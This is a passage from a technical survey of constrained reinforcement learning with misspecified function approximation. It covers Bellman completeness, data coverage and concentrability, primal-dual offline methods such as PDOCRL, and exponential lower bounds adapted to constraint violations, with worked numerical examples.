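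These rates can describe only the part of the error that vanishes with more data. A neural critic adds a second function class with its own approximation error. However good the policy network is, this error enters the reward bound in the same way as the value error e does in the simulator setting. Lu and colleagues prove their final-policy bounds only for tabular and log-linear policies and leave general function approximation to future work.

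## Guarantees and impossibility results for learning from fixed data

A learner with fixed data receives transitions that other policies produced and cannot collect more. If it overestimates a policy's utility, it cannot correct the mistake by running that policy, so the resulting violations appear only after deployment. Fixed-data guarantees therefore depend much more on Bellman completeness than guarantees with a simulator or online data.

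### Why single transitions give a biased error

The Bellman error of a function f at a state-action pair is f(s, a) − (Tf)(s, a), and it is zero everywhere only for the true value function. The data do not contain (Tf)(s, a). They contain single transitions, each of which gives one noisy target y = r + γ·max_a′ f(s′, a′). The average squared distance to that target is

E[ (f(s, a) − y)² ] = ( f(s, a) − (Tf)(s, a) )² + variance of y.

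The variance depends on f, so a learner that minimises the left-hand side favours functions that vary little between possible next states, even when they are wrong.

For example, suppose a state leads to A or B with equal probability, A ends the run with utility 2, B ends it with utility 0, and γ = 0.9. The true values of the first state, A and B are 0.9, 2 and 0 respectively. If half the data come from the first state and the rest equally from A and B, the minimiser gives A the value 1.55 and B the value 0.45. The learner therefore overestimates B's utility, and more data don't correct the error.

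A simulator removes the bias because it can restart at the same state-action pair and draw two independent next states. The product of the two resulting differences f(s, a) − y equals the squared Bellman error on average. However, a fixed dataset from a large state space rarely contains the same pair twice.

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the problem by holding the targets fixed while it fits the next function, but it then needs completeness. Another remedy is to subtract the smallest squared error that any function g in the class achieves on the same targets. The variance cancels, leaving

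‖f − Tf‖² − (distance from Tf to the class)²,

with both terms averaged over the data. Under completeness the second term is zero and the learner gets the exact squared Bellman error. Otherwise the result is too small by up to ε_BE², so a wrong function can look right.

### Coverage

Let d^π(s, a) be the share of its discounted time that policy π spends on the pair (s, a), and let ν(s, a) be the share of the data on that pair. The concentrability coefficient of π is

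C^π = max over s and a of d^π(s, a) / ν(s, a).

If a policy π spends 10% of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, C^π is at least 100. If the Bellman error of f for π has root-mean-square size x on the data, the value that f predicts for π is off by at most √(C^π)·x/(1−γ), which is 0.1 when C^π = 100, x = 0.001 and γ = 0.9. If π visits a pair that the data lack, C^π is infinite and the formula gives no finite bound.

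Full coverage means this ratio is bounded for every policy, and partial coverage means it is bounded for π* alone. Full coverage can be very hard to obtain. In a chain of 20 states where one action moves forward and the other returns to the start, a policy that picks each action half the time needs about 500,000 attempts to reach the end once.

Without a constraint, the learner can often handle partial coverage through pessimism, underestimating poorly covered policies so that it avoids them. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* describes a further problem for primal-dual methods. To update the multiplier, the learner must estimate the utility of every intermediate policy, including policies that the data do not cover. Pessimism is not enough here because, in the two-player argument from the simulator section, an underestimate of utility raises the multiplier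 too far and so weakens the reward bound, while an overestimate weakens the violation bound.

### The first constrained guarantee

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, gave the first guarantee for this setting. In each round, their algorithm uses fitted Q-iteration to search for the best policy under the combined signal for the current multiplier. It then uses fitted Q-evaluation to estimate that policy's reward and utility separately, and adjusts the multiplier according to the estimated shortfall. The algorithm returns a mixture policy.

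They assume full coverage. Their coefficient, written C_all here, averages the worst density ratio over future time steps and all sequences of policies, and it is at least 1. Leaving out a term that vanishes with more rounds of fitting, they prove that with enough data

- the evaluation error is at most (√γ/(1−γ)^(3/2))·√C_all·(2ε_eval + ε);
- the loss from fitted Q-iteration is at most (2γ/(1−γ)³)·√C_all·(2ε_BE + ε).

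Here ε is a sampling error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of transitions. ε_eval is the inherent Bellman error for the update of a fixed policy. Both ε_eval and ε_BE are root-mean-square errors. With γ = 0.9 and C_all = 1, the misfit terms are 60·ε_eval and 3,600·ε_BE.

These bounds cover evaluation and policy learning separately. For the complete constrained algorithm, Le and colleagues assume both misfits are zero. They argue that a sufficiently expressive class can generally make both small, although a larger class can also raise ε_BE.

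Their proof leaves the two errors unspecified until its last step, so they are easy to restore. If e_iter is the loss from fitted Q-iteration and e_eval is the evaluation error, the reward gap is at most e_iter + (2+U)·e_eval, plus an optimisation error that shrinks with more rounds.

The published violation bound is harder to use. One of its terms is 2(R + U·G)/U, where R and G are the largest possible values of the objective and the constraint signal. This term never falls below 2G, so the bound allows any violation. A lemma in the appendix has the smaller term 2R/U, but it treats each policy from fitted Q-iteration as an exact best response to the multiplier. The violation lemma from the simulator section avoids both problems and gives

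violation ≤ ( e_iter + 2(1+U)·e_eval ) / (U − λ*),

again apart from optimisation error. For γ = 0.9, C_all = 1, U = 20 and λ* = 10, and with both misfits equal to ε_BE, the reward gap is at most 4,920·ε_BE and the violation at most 612·ε_BE. A misfit of 0.0001 allows 0.49 and 0.06. This is a reconstruction, not a theorem from the paper, and ε_BE has to cover the combined signal at every multiplier up to U.

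Le and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a car-racing game with convolutional networks, for which neither misfit is likely to be zero. From about 94,000 transitions, it learned a mixture of policies that met limits on braking and on distance from the lane centre, although early iterations violated the braking limit.

### What later methods assume instead

Many later methods replace completeness with an assumption about density ratios. The density ratio of a policy π is w^π(s, a) = d^π(s, a)/ν(s, a). Weighting each transition by w^π turns averages over the data into averages over the state-action pairs that π visits. The learner searches a second function class for a good ratio.

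*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* compares five methods: MBCL (Le and colleagues), PDCA (Hong and Tewari), WSAC (Wei and colleagues), POCC (Zhang and colleagues) and the paper's own method, PDOCRL. The last column of the table shows whether a method needs only a moderate number of standard optimisation steps or must solve a general min-max problem that may be intractable.

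| Method | Coverage | The classes must contain | Needs the data distribution or a reference policy | Standard steps suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCL | full | the update of every function, for every policy | no | yes |
| PDCA | full | action values and density ratios of all policies | no | no |
| WSAC | partial | action values of all policies, density ratio of the reference policy | yes | no |
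| POCC | partial | density ratio of π*, plus an auxiliary function for every candidate ratio | yes | yes |
| PDOCRL | partial | action values of all policies, density ratio of π* | no | yes |

Only MBCL needs completeness. All the conditions in the comparison are exact.

### Spurious saddle points

PDOCRL looks for a saddle point, a pair of choices that neither player can improve alone. One player picks a density ratio w and a policy π, the other a function Q and a multiplier λ, and the payoff is

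L = (1−γ)·Q(s₀, π) + E_data[ w(s, a)·( r + λg + γQ(s′, π) − Q(s, a) ) ] − λ(1−γ)b,

where s₀ is the starting state and Q(s, π) averages Q over the actions of π. The data give an unbiased estimate of L because it contains no squares. If Q ranges over all functions, a saddle point yields an optimal feasible policy. With a restricted class, it may not, even if the class contains the optimal value function for every combination r + λg.

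The paper proves this with an example in which γ = 0.5. From the start state, "left" leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. "Right" leads to a second choice, where "left" gives a reward of 2 per step forever and "right" gives none. Going left immediately has a discounted return of 1, and so does going right and then left, because the larger rewards start a step later. Going right twice has a return of 0.

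The optimal value function therefore gives both first actions the value 1. Suppose the class for Q contains only this function and its larger multiples, and the only available density ratio is the one for the policy that goes left immediately. This ratio gives no weight to the second choice, so L is 0.5 for the policy that goes right twice, the same as for the optimal policy. The mistake can't be detected with any function in the class, and the worthless policy is part of a saddle point.

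In the paper's version, the utility equals the reward and the threshold is zero, so every policy is feasible and the learner loses only reward. Raising the threshold to b = 0.5 makes the learner violate the constraint, even though the optimal policy satisfies it with a margin of 0.5. At the spurious point, L becomes 0.5 + 0.25λ, which is still smallest at λ = 0, so the point remains a saddle point. The multiplier stays at zero while the policy has utility 0 and violates the constraint by 0.5.

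The remedy is to require the action values of every policy in the policy class. Whatever w is, inserting the action values of π for the reward r + λg gives

L = (1−γ)·( V_r(π) + λ·(V_g(π) − b) ),

so the opposing player can always expose the true value of a bad policy. In the example, the action values of the policy that goes right twice would lower L from 0.5 to 0. With one constraint, the class needs only two functions for each policy, Q_r^π and Q_r^π + U·Q_g^π with U = 1 + 1/((1−γ)ξ). The values at intermediate multipliers are weighted averages of these two, and L is linear in Q, so one of the two always lowers L at least as far as the average does.

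Under this condition, PDOCRL returns a mixture policy whose reward gap and violation are both at most of order

C*·(1 + 1/ξ)/(1−γ)² · √( log(size of the classes/δ) / n )

with probability 1−δ, where n is the number of transitions and C* bounds the concentrability of π* and every candidate ratio. For C* = 10, γ = 0.9, ξ = 1 and a logarithm of 20, an error of 0.1 takes about 8 billion transitions, leaving constants out.

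### Whether these guarantees tolerate a misfit

Neither the combined theorem of Le and colleagues nor the one for PDOCRL allows a nonzero misfit. The proof for PDOCRL extends easily, however. Suppose that for each policy the class contains functions within ω of the two required ones at every state-action pair. Replacing an exact function by its approximation changes L by at most 2C*·ω, because the weights w average at most C* over the data. After division by 1−γ, the reward gap and the violation each grow by at most

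2C*·ω/(1−γ),

which is 200ω for C* = 10 and γ = 0.9. This sketch measures ω on the combined function. If the learner builds that function from separate approximations of Q_r and Q_g, the factor 1+U returns. A density-ratio class that misses w* by x on average adds a term of order (1+U)·x/(1−γ)².

The loss in this calculation is proportional to ω, but only because the learner also has a good class of density ratios. The results below show how badly learning can fail without such a class.

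### Realizability with coverage is not enough

The known lower bounds for fixed data concern unconstrained problems, but they extend to constrained ones if we make the reward constant, use the original reward as the utility, and set the threshold b to the value of some good policy. A learner that falls x short of that policy in the original problem then violates the constraint by x. The threshold must be the same in all the problems the learner has to tell apart, since otherwise it would give the learner information about which problem it faces. Lowering b reduces the violation by the same amount, so the lower bound can become vacuous when the threshold is loose enough.

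Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, credit Foster and colleagues with showing in 2021 that a function class containing Q* and data covering π* do not guarantee efficient learning. Having ω = 0 for the optimal value function therefore does not protect a constrained learner against violations, and any useful bound needs a further condition.

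Realizing the values of all policies is not always enough either. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) cites earlier proofs that learning from fixed data can require exponentially many samples even when every policy has linear values and the data cover all policies in a suitable linear sense. Tian and colleagues' algorithm works under the same realizability assumption because a simulator lets it choose where to collect data. PDOCRL also makes this assumption, but it adds a realizable density ratio and the stricter kind of coverage.

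Realizability is enough in some cases between these failures and full completeness. Zanette's 2023 analysis replaces ε_BE in the bound with a local measure of how well the class represents the Bellman updates of functions whose own Bellman error is small. The representation error can be small near the true value function, because the Bellman update leaves that function unchanged.

The two-state example from the background section, where fitted Q-evaluation diverges, shows the difference. The class consists of multiples θ·(1, 2), and the true value is zero. With equal data from both states, the function with weight θ has a squared Bellman error of 0.34θ², and the squared distance from its update to the class is 0.324θ². The corrected loss from the start of this section subtracts the second from the first, leaving 0.016θ², which is smallest at θ = 0. Minimising it therefore gives the correct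 value, but it is only about 5% of the squared Bellman error, so sampling noise can easily hide it. If exactly one third of the data come from the first state, both terms equal 0.24θ². The corrected loss is then zero for every θ, and even infinite data cannot identify the true value.

A constrained learner would need this local condition for the utility of every policy that it evaluates.

### The square-root law

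With full coverage, the loss from a nonzero ε_BE grows in proportion to ε_BE, as in the bounds of Le and colleagues. Golowich and Moitra prove that partial coverage changes this. They study episodic problems with linear function classes and measure the misfit at the worst state-action pair. Their algorithm returns a policy π̂ that satisfies, for every policy π,

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ coverage(π)·poly(d, H)·( √ε_BE + 1/√n )

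on average over its random choices. The coverage term is small if the average features that π visits lie in directions that occur often in the data. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on √ε_BE in general, even with two features, two steps and four actions.

Without the other factors, ε_BE = 0.01 gives a loss of 0.01 under a linear law and 0.1 under the square-root law. Reducing the loss to 0.01 under the square-root law requires ε_BE = 0.0001. The detailed upper bound also holds only for ε_BE ≤ c₀/(B²H²d³), where B limits the length of the weight vectors and c₀ is an unspecified small constant. With d = H = 10 and B = 1, the limit is c₀/100,000, so 0.01 is far outside the theorem's range.

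A simplified version of their construction shows the source of the difficulty. At the second step, the learner has two actions, with features close to (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The reward is the second feature plus θ₁ times the first. The data contain only features in the direction (0, 1), so the learner cannot tell whether θ₁ is 1 or −1. The data do cover a policy that picks each action half the time, because its average features are (0, 1), and this policy earns 1 for either value of θ₁.

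Suppose the second features differ by a small amount ε, within the allowed misfit. A learner that maximises the part of the reward it knows always chooses the action with the larger second feature. It gains at most ε/2 from that feature but earns about 0 in total if θ₁ has the wrong sign. Choosing at random avoids this large loss but gives up reward in states where the second features differ enough to matter.

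The algorithm handles this by adding random noise of size σ to its weights before it picks the best action. The noise lowers the value by about σ, and the misfit lowers it by about ε_BE/σ, because less noise makes the choice more sensitive to small errors. The best choice is σ = √ε_BE. With ε_BE = 0.01, this gives σ = 0.1 and a total loss of about 0.2, compared with about 1.01 at σ = 0.01 and 0.52 at σ = 0.5. The lower bound rules out any better scheme by including states with many different gaps between the second features, each only slightly larger than the last. The learner cannot behave very differently in neighbouring states, yet it has to randomise where the gap is tiny and commit to one action where the gap is of order √ε_BE.

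Let this reward be the utility, with threshold b = 1. In the simplified version, the random policy is feasible, and the policy that relies on the known part can violate the constraint by almost 1. The best policy has a utility of nearly 2, so the Slater constant is almost 1. This slack does not help the learner, because the data do not show which action provides it.

The comparison policy in the lower bound is not the optimal policy, and Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss becomes linear when the data cover an optimal one. Such coverage is less likely to make the loss linear when there is a constraint. If the reward is constant, every feasible policy is optimal for the constrained problem, including one with much less utility than the maximum. The data can therefore cover an optimal feasible policy without covering the policy with the most utility. If the comparison policy has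 the same value throughout Golowich and Moitra's full construction, the violation is also of order √ε_BE.

### Failure despite completeness

For general function classes, partial coverage can defeat the learner even when ε_BE = 0. Liu and colleagues construct a family of problems in which a class of only four functions contains Q* and is complete, and the concentrability of π* is at most about 2. Yet the number of samples needed for a loss of ε is at least of order

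(1/ε)·min{ √S, 1/Δ² },

where S is the number of states and Δ is the smallest advantage of the best action over the others. S can be as large as one likes and Δ as small.

In this construction, the first action leads to a state in one of two large groups, A or B. Every state in group B leads to a state where an action in the data earns 1. Every state in group A leads to a state where one of two actions earns 1, but neither appears in the data, so the learner would have to guess. The learner should therefore start with the action that leads to group B.

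The data consist of separate transitions. Some show which state follows the first action and others show where such a state leads, but there are so many states that the same one rarely appears in both. The value function doesn't help, because every state in both groups has the value 1. The only other clue is that the correct first action has a slightly higher chance of an immediate reward, 1/2 + Δ instead of 1/2, and detecting this takes about 1/Δ² samples. For S = 10¹² and Δ = 0.001, both terms in the minimum are a million. Even with complete trajectories, longer chains of intermediate states give a similar bound, with 2^H as a third term in the minimum.

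The learner may thus have an almost exact estimate of the optimal value function and still be unable to identify which policy is safe. If the signal is the utility and the threshold is close to the best attainable value, this failure causes a constraint violation unrelated to approximation error. Golowich and Moitra's algorithm succeeds under partial coverage for linear classes with zero ε_BE, so the failure depends on the flexibility of a general function class.

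Liu and colleagues also identify conditions that, together with completeness, restore efficient learning. One is a sizeable gap Δ. This condition fits constrained problems poorly, because π* often has to randomise between actions, and it can do so only where those actions have equal value for the combined reward r + λ*g. The gap is therefore zero in exactly the states where the constraint determines the choice. Another is regularisation, such as an entropy bonus, with which the required number of samples grows like 1/ε². This guarantee applies to the regularised objective, so a constrained learner would still have to account for the constraint violation that regularisation causes.

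## Lower bounds when the learner chooses its data

With fixed data, a learner can fail because the data leave out the actions that matter. A learner that can run any policy, or query a simulator anywhere, avoids this problem, but it can still need exponentially many samples if its function class is misspecified. Whether it does depends mainly on ω√d, where ω is the largest error of the best linear fit over all state-action pairs and d is the number of features.

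Most of the lower bounds are for unconstrained problems, but they extend to constrained problems in the same way as for fixed data. The utility becomes the signal that the learner has to find.

### One rewarding leaf in a binary tree

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) starts from a problem that no learner can solve quickly. The states form a binary tree with H levels. Each state above the leaves has two actions, one leading to the left child and the other to the right. One of the 2^(H−1) leaves gives a reward of 1, and every other state gives 0. The learner knows the whole tree but not which leaf has the reward.

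Trying an empty leaf rules out only that leaf. To find the right one with probability 0.9, the learner must try about 90% of the leaves in the worst case. For H = 20 there are 524,288 leaves, so this takes about 472,000 attempts.

Du and colleagues construct features that fit well but give the learner no help in generalising from some leaves to others. The construction works because a high-dimensional space has room for many unit vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions typically have an inner product of size about 1/√m. If m is at least 8·ln(N)/ω², the inner product exceeds ω in size with probability at most 1/N². N random vectors form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so with probability above one half no pair exceeds ω. The number of nearly orthogonal vectors can therefore grow exponentially with the dimension.

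Each state i gets one of these vectors, p_i. Its two actions have the feature vectors (p_i, 0) and (0, p_i), so the feature dimension is d = 2m. For H = 20 and ω = 0.1, d is 22,182 and the tree has about a million states.

The values of every policy are then linear to within ω. On each level, only one state lies on the path to the rewarding leaf, and only one of its actions continues along that path. Call this state s_h and this action a_h. No other pair on the level can lead to the reward, so Q^π is zero at all of them. Take the weight vector

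w = Q^π(s_h, a_h)·φ(s_h, a_h).

The prediction is exact at (s_h, a_h). It is also exact for the other action in every state, where both the prediction and the true value are zero. For a_h in other states, the prediction is at most ω in absolute value because the vectors are nearly orthogonal.

The weight vector is a multiple of the feature vector of the pair that the learner is looking for. The features don't depend on which leaf has the reward, so the learner can work out the weights only after it has found that leaf.

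In general, Du and colleagues prove that there are problems in which an algorithm needs at least of order

min{ |S|, 2^H, exp(dω²/16) }

trajectories to return, with probability 0.9, a policy whose value is within 1/2 of the best. Here |S| is the number of states. (They write δ for ω.) The first two terms reflect the size of the tree, and the third reflects how many nearly orthogonal vectors fit into d dimensions. For ω = 0.1, the third term is below 2 at d = 1,000, so the theorem does not rule out fast learning. At d = 100,000 it is about 10²⁷, and one of the other terms sets the bound for any tree of up to 90 levels.

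The bound holds even if the learner knows all transitions and can start from any state, so the difficulty is not exploration in the usual sense. A richer function class does not help either. If it contains these linear functions, it fits the problem at least as well, but the learner still has no information about the leaf.

The same tree also gives a lower bound for learners that use an approximately linear transition model, if ω measures the error in each single transition probability. Jin's regret bound avoids this result because it measures the error in total variation, which adds up the errors over all next states. With hundreds of thousands of possible next states, individually small errors can add up to far more than 1, the largest possible distance between two distributions.

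The exponential lower bound also holds for policy classes that contain the optimal policy. Suppose a single feature equals +1 for "left" and −1 for "right", with a separate weight for each level. The policy that takes the correct turn at each level is exactly linear in this feature and reaches the rewarding leaf, but Du and colleagues show that finding it still takes on the order of 2^H trajectories. This is consistent with the policy gradient bounds of Ding and colleagues, because the transfer error can be large for a learner that almost never visits the rewarding path.

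### Whether the features are good

The lower bound started a debate about what counts as a good representation. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, point out that the features in the example contain no information about the reward. Anyone can generate them at random without knowing which leaf is the right one. They state the point for a bandit problem, in which the learner makes a single choice among N actions and only one earns a reward. Random features fit any such problem to within ω as soon as

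ω√d ≥ √(8·ln N).

With 100,000 features, an error of ω = 0.1 is easy to achieve, because random features achieve it for up to about 10⁵⁴ actions.

If a few features achieve a very small error, on the other hand, they must depend on the reward function, and a learner can use them. Van Roy and Dong prove this with an algorithm that keeps a set of plausible weight vectors, namely those whose root-mean-square error on the observed rewards is at most ω. It always tries the action on which these vectors disagree most. Every such trial reduces the disagreement in some direction, and with d features there are only d independent directions. For features of length at most 1, the algorithm finds an action within ε of the best after at most

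3d·ln(1 + 1/(dω²))

trials, provided that ε is at least 2ω(1 + √(3d·ln(1 + 1/(dω²)))). The number of actions does not appear. For ε = 1/4, it is enough that ω√d ≤ 0.01. With 100 features and ω = 0.001, the learner needs fewer than 2,800 trials, even if there are billions of actions.

Du and colleagues argue that their example is not pathological, because almost any randomly chosen features produce it and the last layer of a modern neural network often has very many features. The two papers agree on the mathematics, and together they imply that a small ω does not by itself make a representation good, because the same ω can be excellent for 100 features and worthless for 100,000. Neither paper measures whether the features of trained networks are informative in this sense.

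### The price of accuracy beyond ω√d

In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) study a bandit problem without noise, so one query reveals an action's exact reward. They work out how the number of queries the learner needs depends on its target accuracy ε.

For the lower bound, they rescale the example. If the hidden reward is ε instead of 1, the vectors' inner products may be as large as ω/ε and the fit is still accurate to ω. A larger inner product allows more vectors and therefore more actions. For every ε above ω, there are features for which the learner needs at least

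½·exp( ((d−1)/8)·(ω/ε)² )

queries on average.

The upper bound holds for any features. The learner queries a core set of at most 4d·ln(ln d) + 16 actions and fits a weight vector by weighted least squares. A suitable core set exists by a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz on the design of experiments. The same Cauchy–Schwarz step as in the simulator setting then shows that the prediction for every action is off by at most ω(1 + √(2d)). The value of the action with the highest prediction is therefore at most twice that amount below the value of the best action.

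The table shows both results for d = 10,000 and ω = 0.001.

| Accuracy demanded | As a multiple of ω | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 2 | at least 10¹³⁵ |
| 0.005 | 5 | at least 10²¹ |
| 0.01 | 10 | at least 134,000 |
| 0.02 | 20 | at least 11 |
| above 0.285 | above 285 | at most about 89,000 |

The lower bound breaks down between 10ω and 20ω, while the guarantee holds only above 285ω. Both limits grow like ω√d, so they differ only by constants and logarithmic factors. A learner can achieve an accuracy of order ω√d, but in the worst case it cannot do much better.

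For a random-feature bandit with about a million actions, the upper bound allows a prediction error of about 15, even though rewards never exceed 1. The bound is therefore vacuous in this case, which is consistent with the lower bound.

Ordinary supervised learning avoids this difficulty. Lattimore and colleagues note that if a learner is judged by its mean squared error on new examples from its training distribution, the error after n examples is of order d/n + ω², so the misfit term is not multiplied by d. In the tree, predicting zero everywhere would give a very small mean squared error, because the prediction is wrong at only one leaf in 524,288. But a reinforcement learner has to find that leaf, because it is looking for the action with the highest value.

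The bound is a worst case over features, and some sets of features are much easier. Lattimore and colleagues define a number λ_q, unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier, that measures how well q queried actions represent the rest. For a given choice of q actions, they consider the largest possible ratio between a linear function's maximum over all actions and its maximum over those q. λ_q is the smallest such ratio over all choices of q actions. With q queries, the best prediction error that any learner can guarantee lies between about (1+λ_q)ω and (1+2λ_q)ω. If every feature vector is a weighted average of the same q vectors, no linear function can exceed its maximum over those q, so λ_q = 1. The error is then at most about 3ω, however many features there are.

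The upper bound extends to reinforcement learning with a generative model. Lattimore and colleagues prove that if every policy's values are linear to within ω, then policy iteration with rollouts from a core set returns a policy within order √d·ω/(1−γ)² of the best. They believe that the factor 1/(1−γ)² cannot be improved either. Tian and colleagues' error floor for constrained problems has the same form, with an additional 1/ξ.

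### Losses in every episode

For online learning, the same example shows why the best known regret bounds contain a term linear in the number of episodes K. Zanette and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches the upper bound for their ELEANOR algorithm up to logarithmic factors, including the linear term of order H·√d·ε_BE·K when values are at most 1.

In their construction, episodes alternate between two starting states. From the first, the learner faces an exactly linear bandit with noisy rewards, which accounts for the √K term. From the second, it goes through a chain of bandits, one per step, each with A actions and nearly orthogonal features. One action at each step gives a reward of 1/(2H) and the others give zero. All actions at a step lead to the same next state, so a constant feature represents the value of that state exactly. The misfit in a Bellman update then comes only from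 the rewards, and ε_BE is no larger than the misfit in a single bandit.

The lower bound requires at least about 2K actions at each step. With 2K actions, a learner that tries a new action in every episode until it finds the rewarding one gets no reward in about three quarters of the K episodes. Once K is much larger than the number of actions, the learner can find the best action in each bandit and stop incurring losses. The linear term is therefore a worst case over problems whose number of actions grows with K, and it does not show that a learner must keep incurring losses indefinitely in one fixed problem.

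The logarithm also matters at realistic sizes. The reward hidden in each bandit is about √(d/(8·ln A)) times ε_BE. With 1,000 features, a million episodes and two million actions, this factor is about 2.9, whereas √d is about 32.

An algorithm that ignores the misfit can do far worse than this lower bound. Lattimore and colleagues give an example for LinUCB, the bandit version of the optimistic rule from the online setting, which picks the action with the highest sum of estimate and bonus. In the first half of the rounds, the learner has only one action, whose features alternate between (ω, 0), with reward −ω/2, and (0, ω), with reward ω/2. The weights (0.5, −0.5) fit these rewards to within ω, but the least-squares fit approaches (−0.5, 0.5).

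In the second half, the learner can choose between an action with features (2, 1) and true reward 0.5 and an action with features (0, 0) and true reward 0. The learner estimates about −0.5 for the better action, and after a long first half the bonus is too small to raise that estimate above 0. It therefore picks the worthless action every time and learns nothing from it, because that action's features are zero. The loss is 0.5 in each of these rounds however small ω is, provided the first half is long compared with 1/ω².

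A bonus that accounts for ω adds about 3 to the estimate for the better action, so the learner tries it. If the signal in this example is the utility, raising the Lagrange multiplier does not help a learner without this correction, because the multiplier only magnifies an estimate with the wrong sign.

### Exponential cost with an exact optimal value function

The upper bounds above for reinforcement learning assume either that the values of all policies are nearly linear or, for ELEANOR, that the inherent Bellman error is small. If only the optimal value function is linear, learning can require exponentially many queries, even when it is exactly linear. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) prove this for a learner with a simulator in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*. Any such learner that guarantees a loss of at most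 9/128 needs at least min{ e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H) } queries in the worst case, where Ω(·) hides constants.

The lower bound uses problems with a huge number of actions, whose vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other. One special action is best in every state. Taking it earns a large reward and ends the episode. Any other action leads one level deeper into a tree, where the special action is still best but earns less. On the last level, each of the other actions earns a reward of 1 with a tiny probability that depends on the special action, and 0 otherwise.

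These rare rewards are needed to keep the optimal value function exactly linear. An action slightly aligned with the special action has a slightly higher linear prediction, so its true value must also be higher. On the last level, the rare rewards supply this extra value. On earlier levels, the value of a wrong action must equal the value of taking the special action one level later, and Weisz and colleagues adjust the length of the feature vectors to achieve this. The features cannot reveal which action is special, so each action's vector gets the length that would satisfy this condition if that action were the special one.

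The differences in value shrink by a constant factor from each level to the next. At the start, the special action is better than any other by at least 1/4, but on the last level the differences are too small to detect. If inner products are at most 1/4, H = 50 and d = 2,001, there are about 6 million actions, and a wrong action on the last level earns a reward at most once in about 1.9 billion attempts. The learner can therefore do little better than try the actions one by one. The proof gives a lower bound of about 430,000 queries on average.

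Least-squares value iteration is the natural algorithm here, but its error can grow exponentially with the horizon H. Each fit can multiply the error from the level below by up to 2 + √(2d), which is about 6.5 for d = 10 features, so over 10 levels the error can grow by a factor of more than 100 million. Weisz and colleagues show that the algorithm still succeeds with about H⁵·(2d)^(H+1)/ε² queries, because that many samples can make the initial error small enough to offset this growth.

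The large number of actions cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of queries in Lattimore and colleagues' upper bound does not depend on it when all policies have linear values. Randomness also matters. Weisz and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm by Wen and Van Roy that makes at most d suboptimal choices over any number of episodes when transitions and rewards are deterministic and the optimal value function is exactly linear. The tree of Du and colleagues is also deterministic, but there a misfit alone is enough to make learning require exponentially many samples.

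### Hiding the utility instead of the reward

A small change turns the tree of Du and colleagues into a constrained problem, although this adaptation is not a theorem from any of the papers above. Let the reward be zero everywhere, the utility of the hidden leaf be 1, and the threshold be b = 1/2. Q_r is then exactly linear for every policy, and Q_g is linear to within ω. The policy that goes straight to the hidden leaf has utility 1, so Slater's condition holds with ξ = 1/2.

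A policy satisfies the constraint only if it reaches the hidden leaf at least half the time. Suppose the leaf is equally likely to be any of the n leaves, and the learner returns a policy after trying m of them. It has found the leaf with probability at most m/n. Otherwise, the n−m untried leaves are equally likely, and since the probabilities with which the returned policy reaches them add up to at most 1, its utility is on average at most 1/(n−m). Combining the two cases gives

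average utility ≤ m/n + ((n−m)/n)·(1/(n−m)) = (m+1)/n.

The average violation is therefore at least b − (m+1)/n, and the violation is at least as large as this average for at least one position of the leaf. For H = 20 and m = 50,000, the average is at least 0.40, and the violation cannot exceed 0.5. In more than 90% of cases, the learner hasn't found the leaf and returns a policy that falls short by almost the full 0.5.

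Apart from its finite length, the problem satisfies the realizability assumption of Tian and colleagues with ω = 0.1 and d = 22,182. This failure does not contradict their bound on the violation, because the product √d·ω in the bound is about 15, which exceeds the largest possible utility even before the other factors are included.

Raising the multiplier λ does not help a primal-dual method find the leaf, because the combined reward r + λg is λ times the hidden signal, and a larger λ only makes the leaf more valuable. A large slack does not help either. For a general threshold b, the Slater constant is 1−b, and a learner that has not found the leaf violates the constraint by about b. With b = 0.1, the slack is 0.9, but the learner still falls short by nearly 0.1.

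During online learning, the violations add up from the first episode. The expected utility in episode k is at most k/n, so the expected soft violation over K episodes is at least

b·K − K(K+1)/(2n).

After 50,000 episodes in the example, this is about 22,600, compared with a maximum of 25,000. The hard violation is at least as large. The growth is nearly linear until K is comparable to the number of leaves. Once the learner has found the leaf, surpluses can reduce the soft violation but not the hard violation.

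The result depends on the learner not knowing a safe policy in advance. Suppose the learner knows that an extra action at the start ends the episode with utility 1/2. It can then satisfy the constraint without finding the hidden leaf. If that leaf also earns a reward of 1, the same misfit makes the learner lose reward instead of violating the constraint.

Scaling down the utility extends the example to small ω. If the leaf has a utility of 0.01 and the threshold is 0.005, then ω is 0.001, and a learner with too few samples falls short by about 0.005, or 5ω. With 100 times as many features for the same tree, the inner products can be 10 times smaller, so the violation can reach 50ω. The √d in the violation bound of Tian and colleagues is therefore necessary, up to logarithmic factors. In these examples, however, the slack ξ is only as large as the violation, so they do not show whether the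 additional factor 1/ξ is necessary.

The problems of Weisz and colleagues can be adapted in the same way, with zero reward and their reward as the utility. In the example with H = 50, the best policy has a utility of about 0.75, whichever action is special, while a policy that starts with any other action has at most about 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, Slater's condition holds with ξ of about 0.15, and every wrong first action leads to a violation of at least about 0.1. A learner that makes far fewer queries than there are actions will almost always start with a wrong one. The optimal value function for the combined reward r + λg is still exactly linear for every multiplier λ, so satisfying the constraint can take exponentially many queries even when this form of realizability holds exactly.

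## Whether violation degrades faster than reward

For a mixture policy, the proved bounds on the reward gap and the violation both grow in proportion to the misspecification error ω. Stricter measures of violation behave differently, since a guarantee of zero violation no longer holds once ω passes a threshold, and hard violation can grow with every episode while regret and soft violation stay at zero.

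### The average violation of a mixture policy

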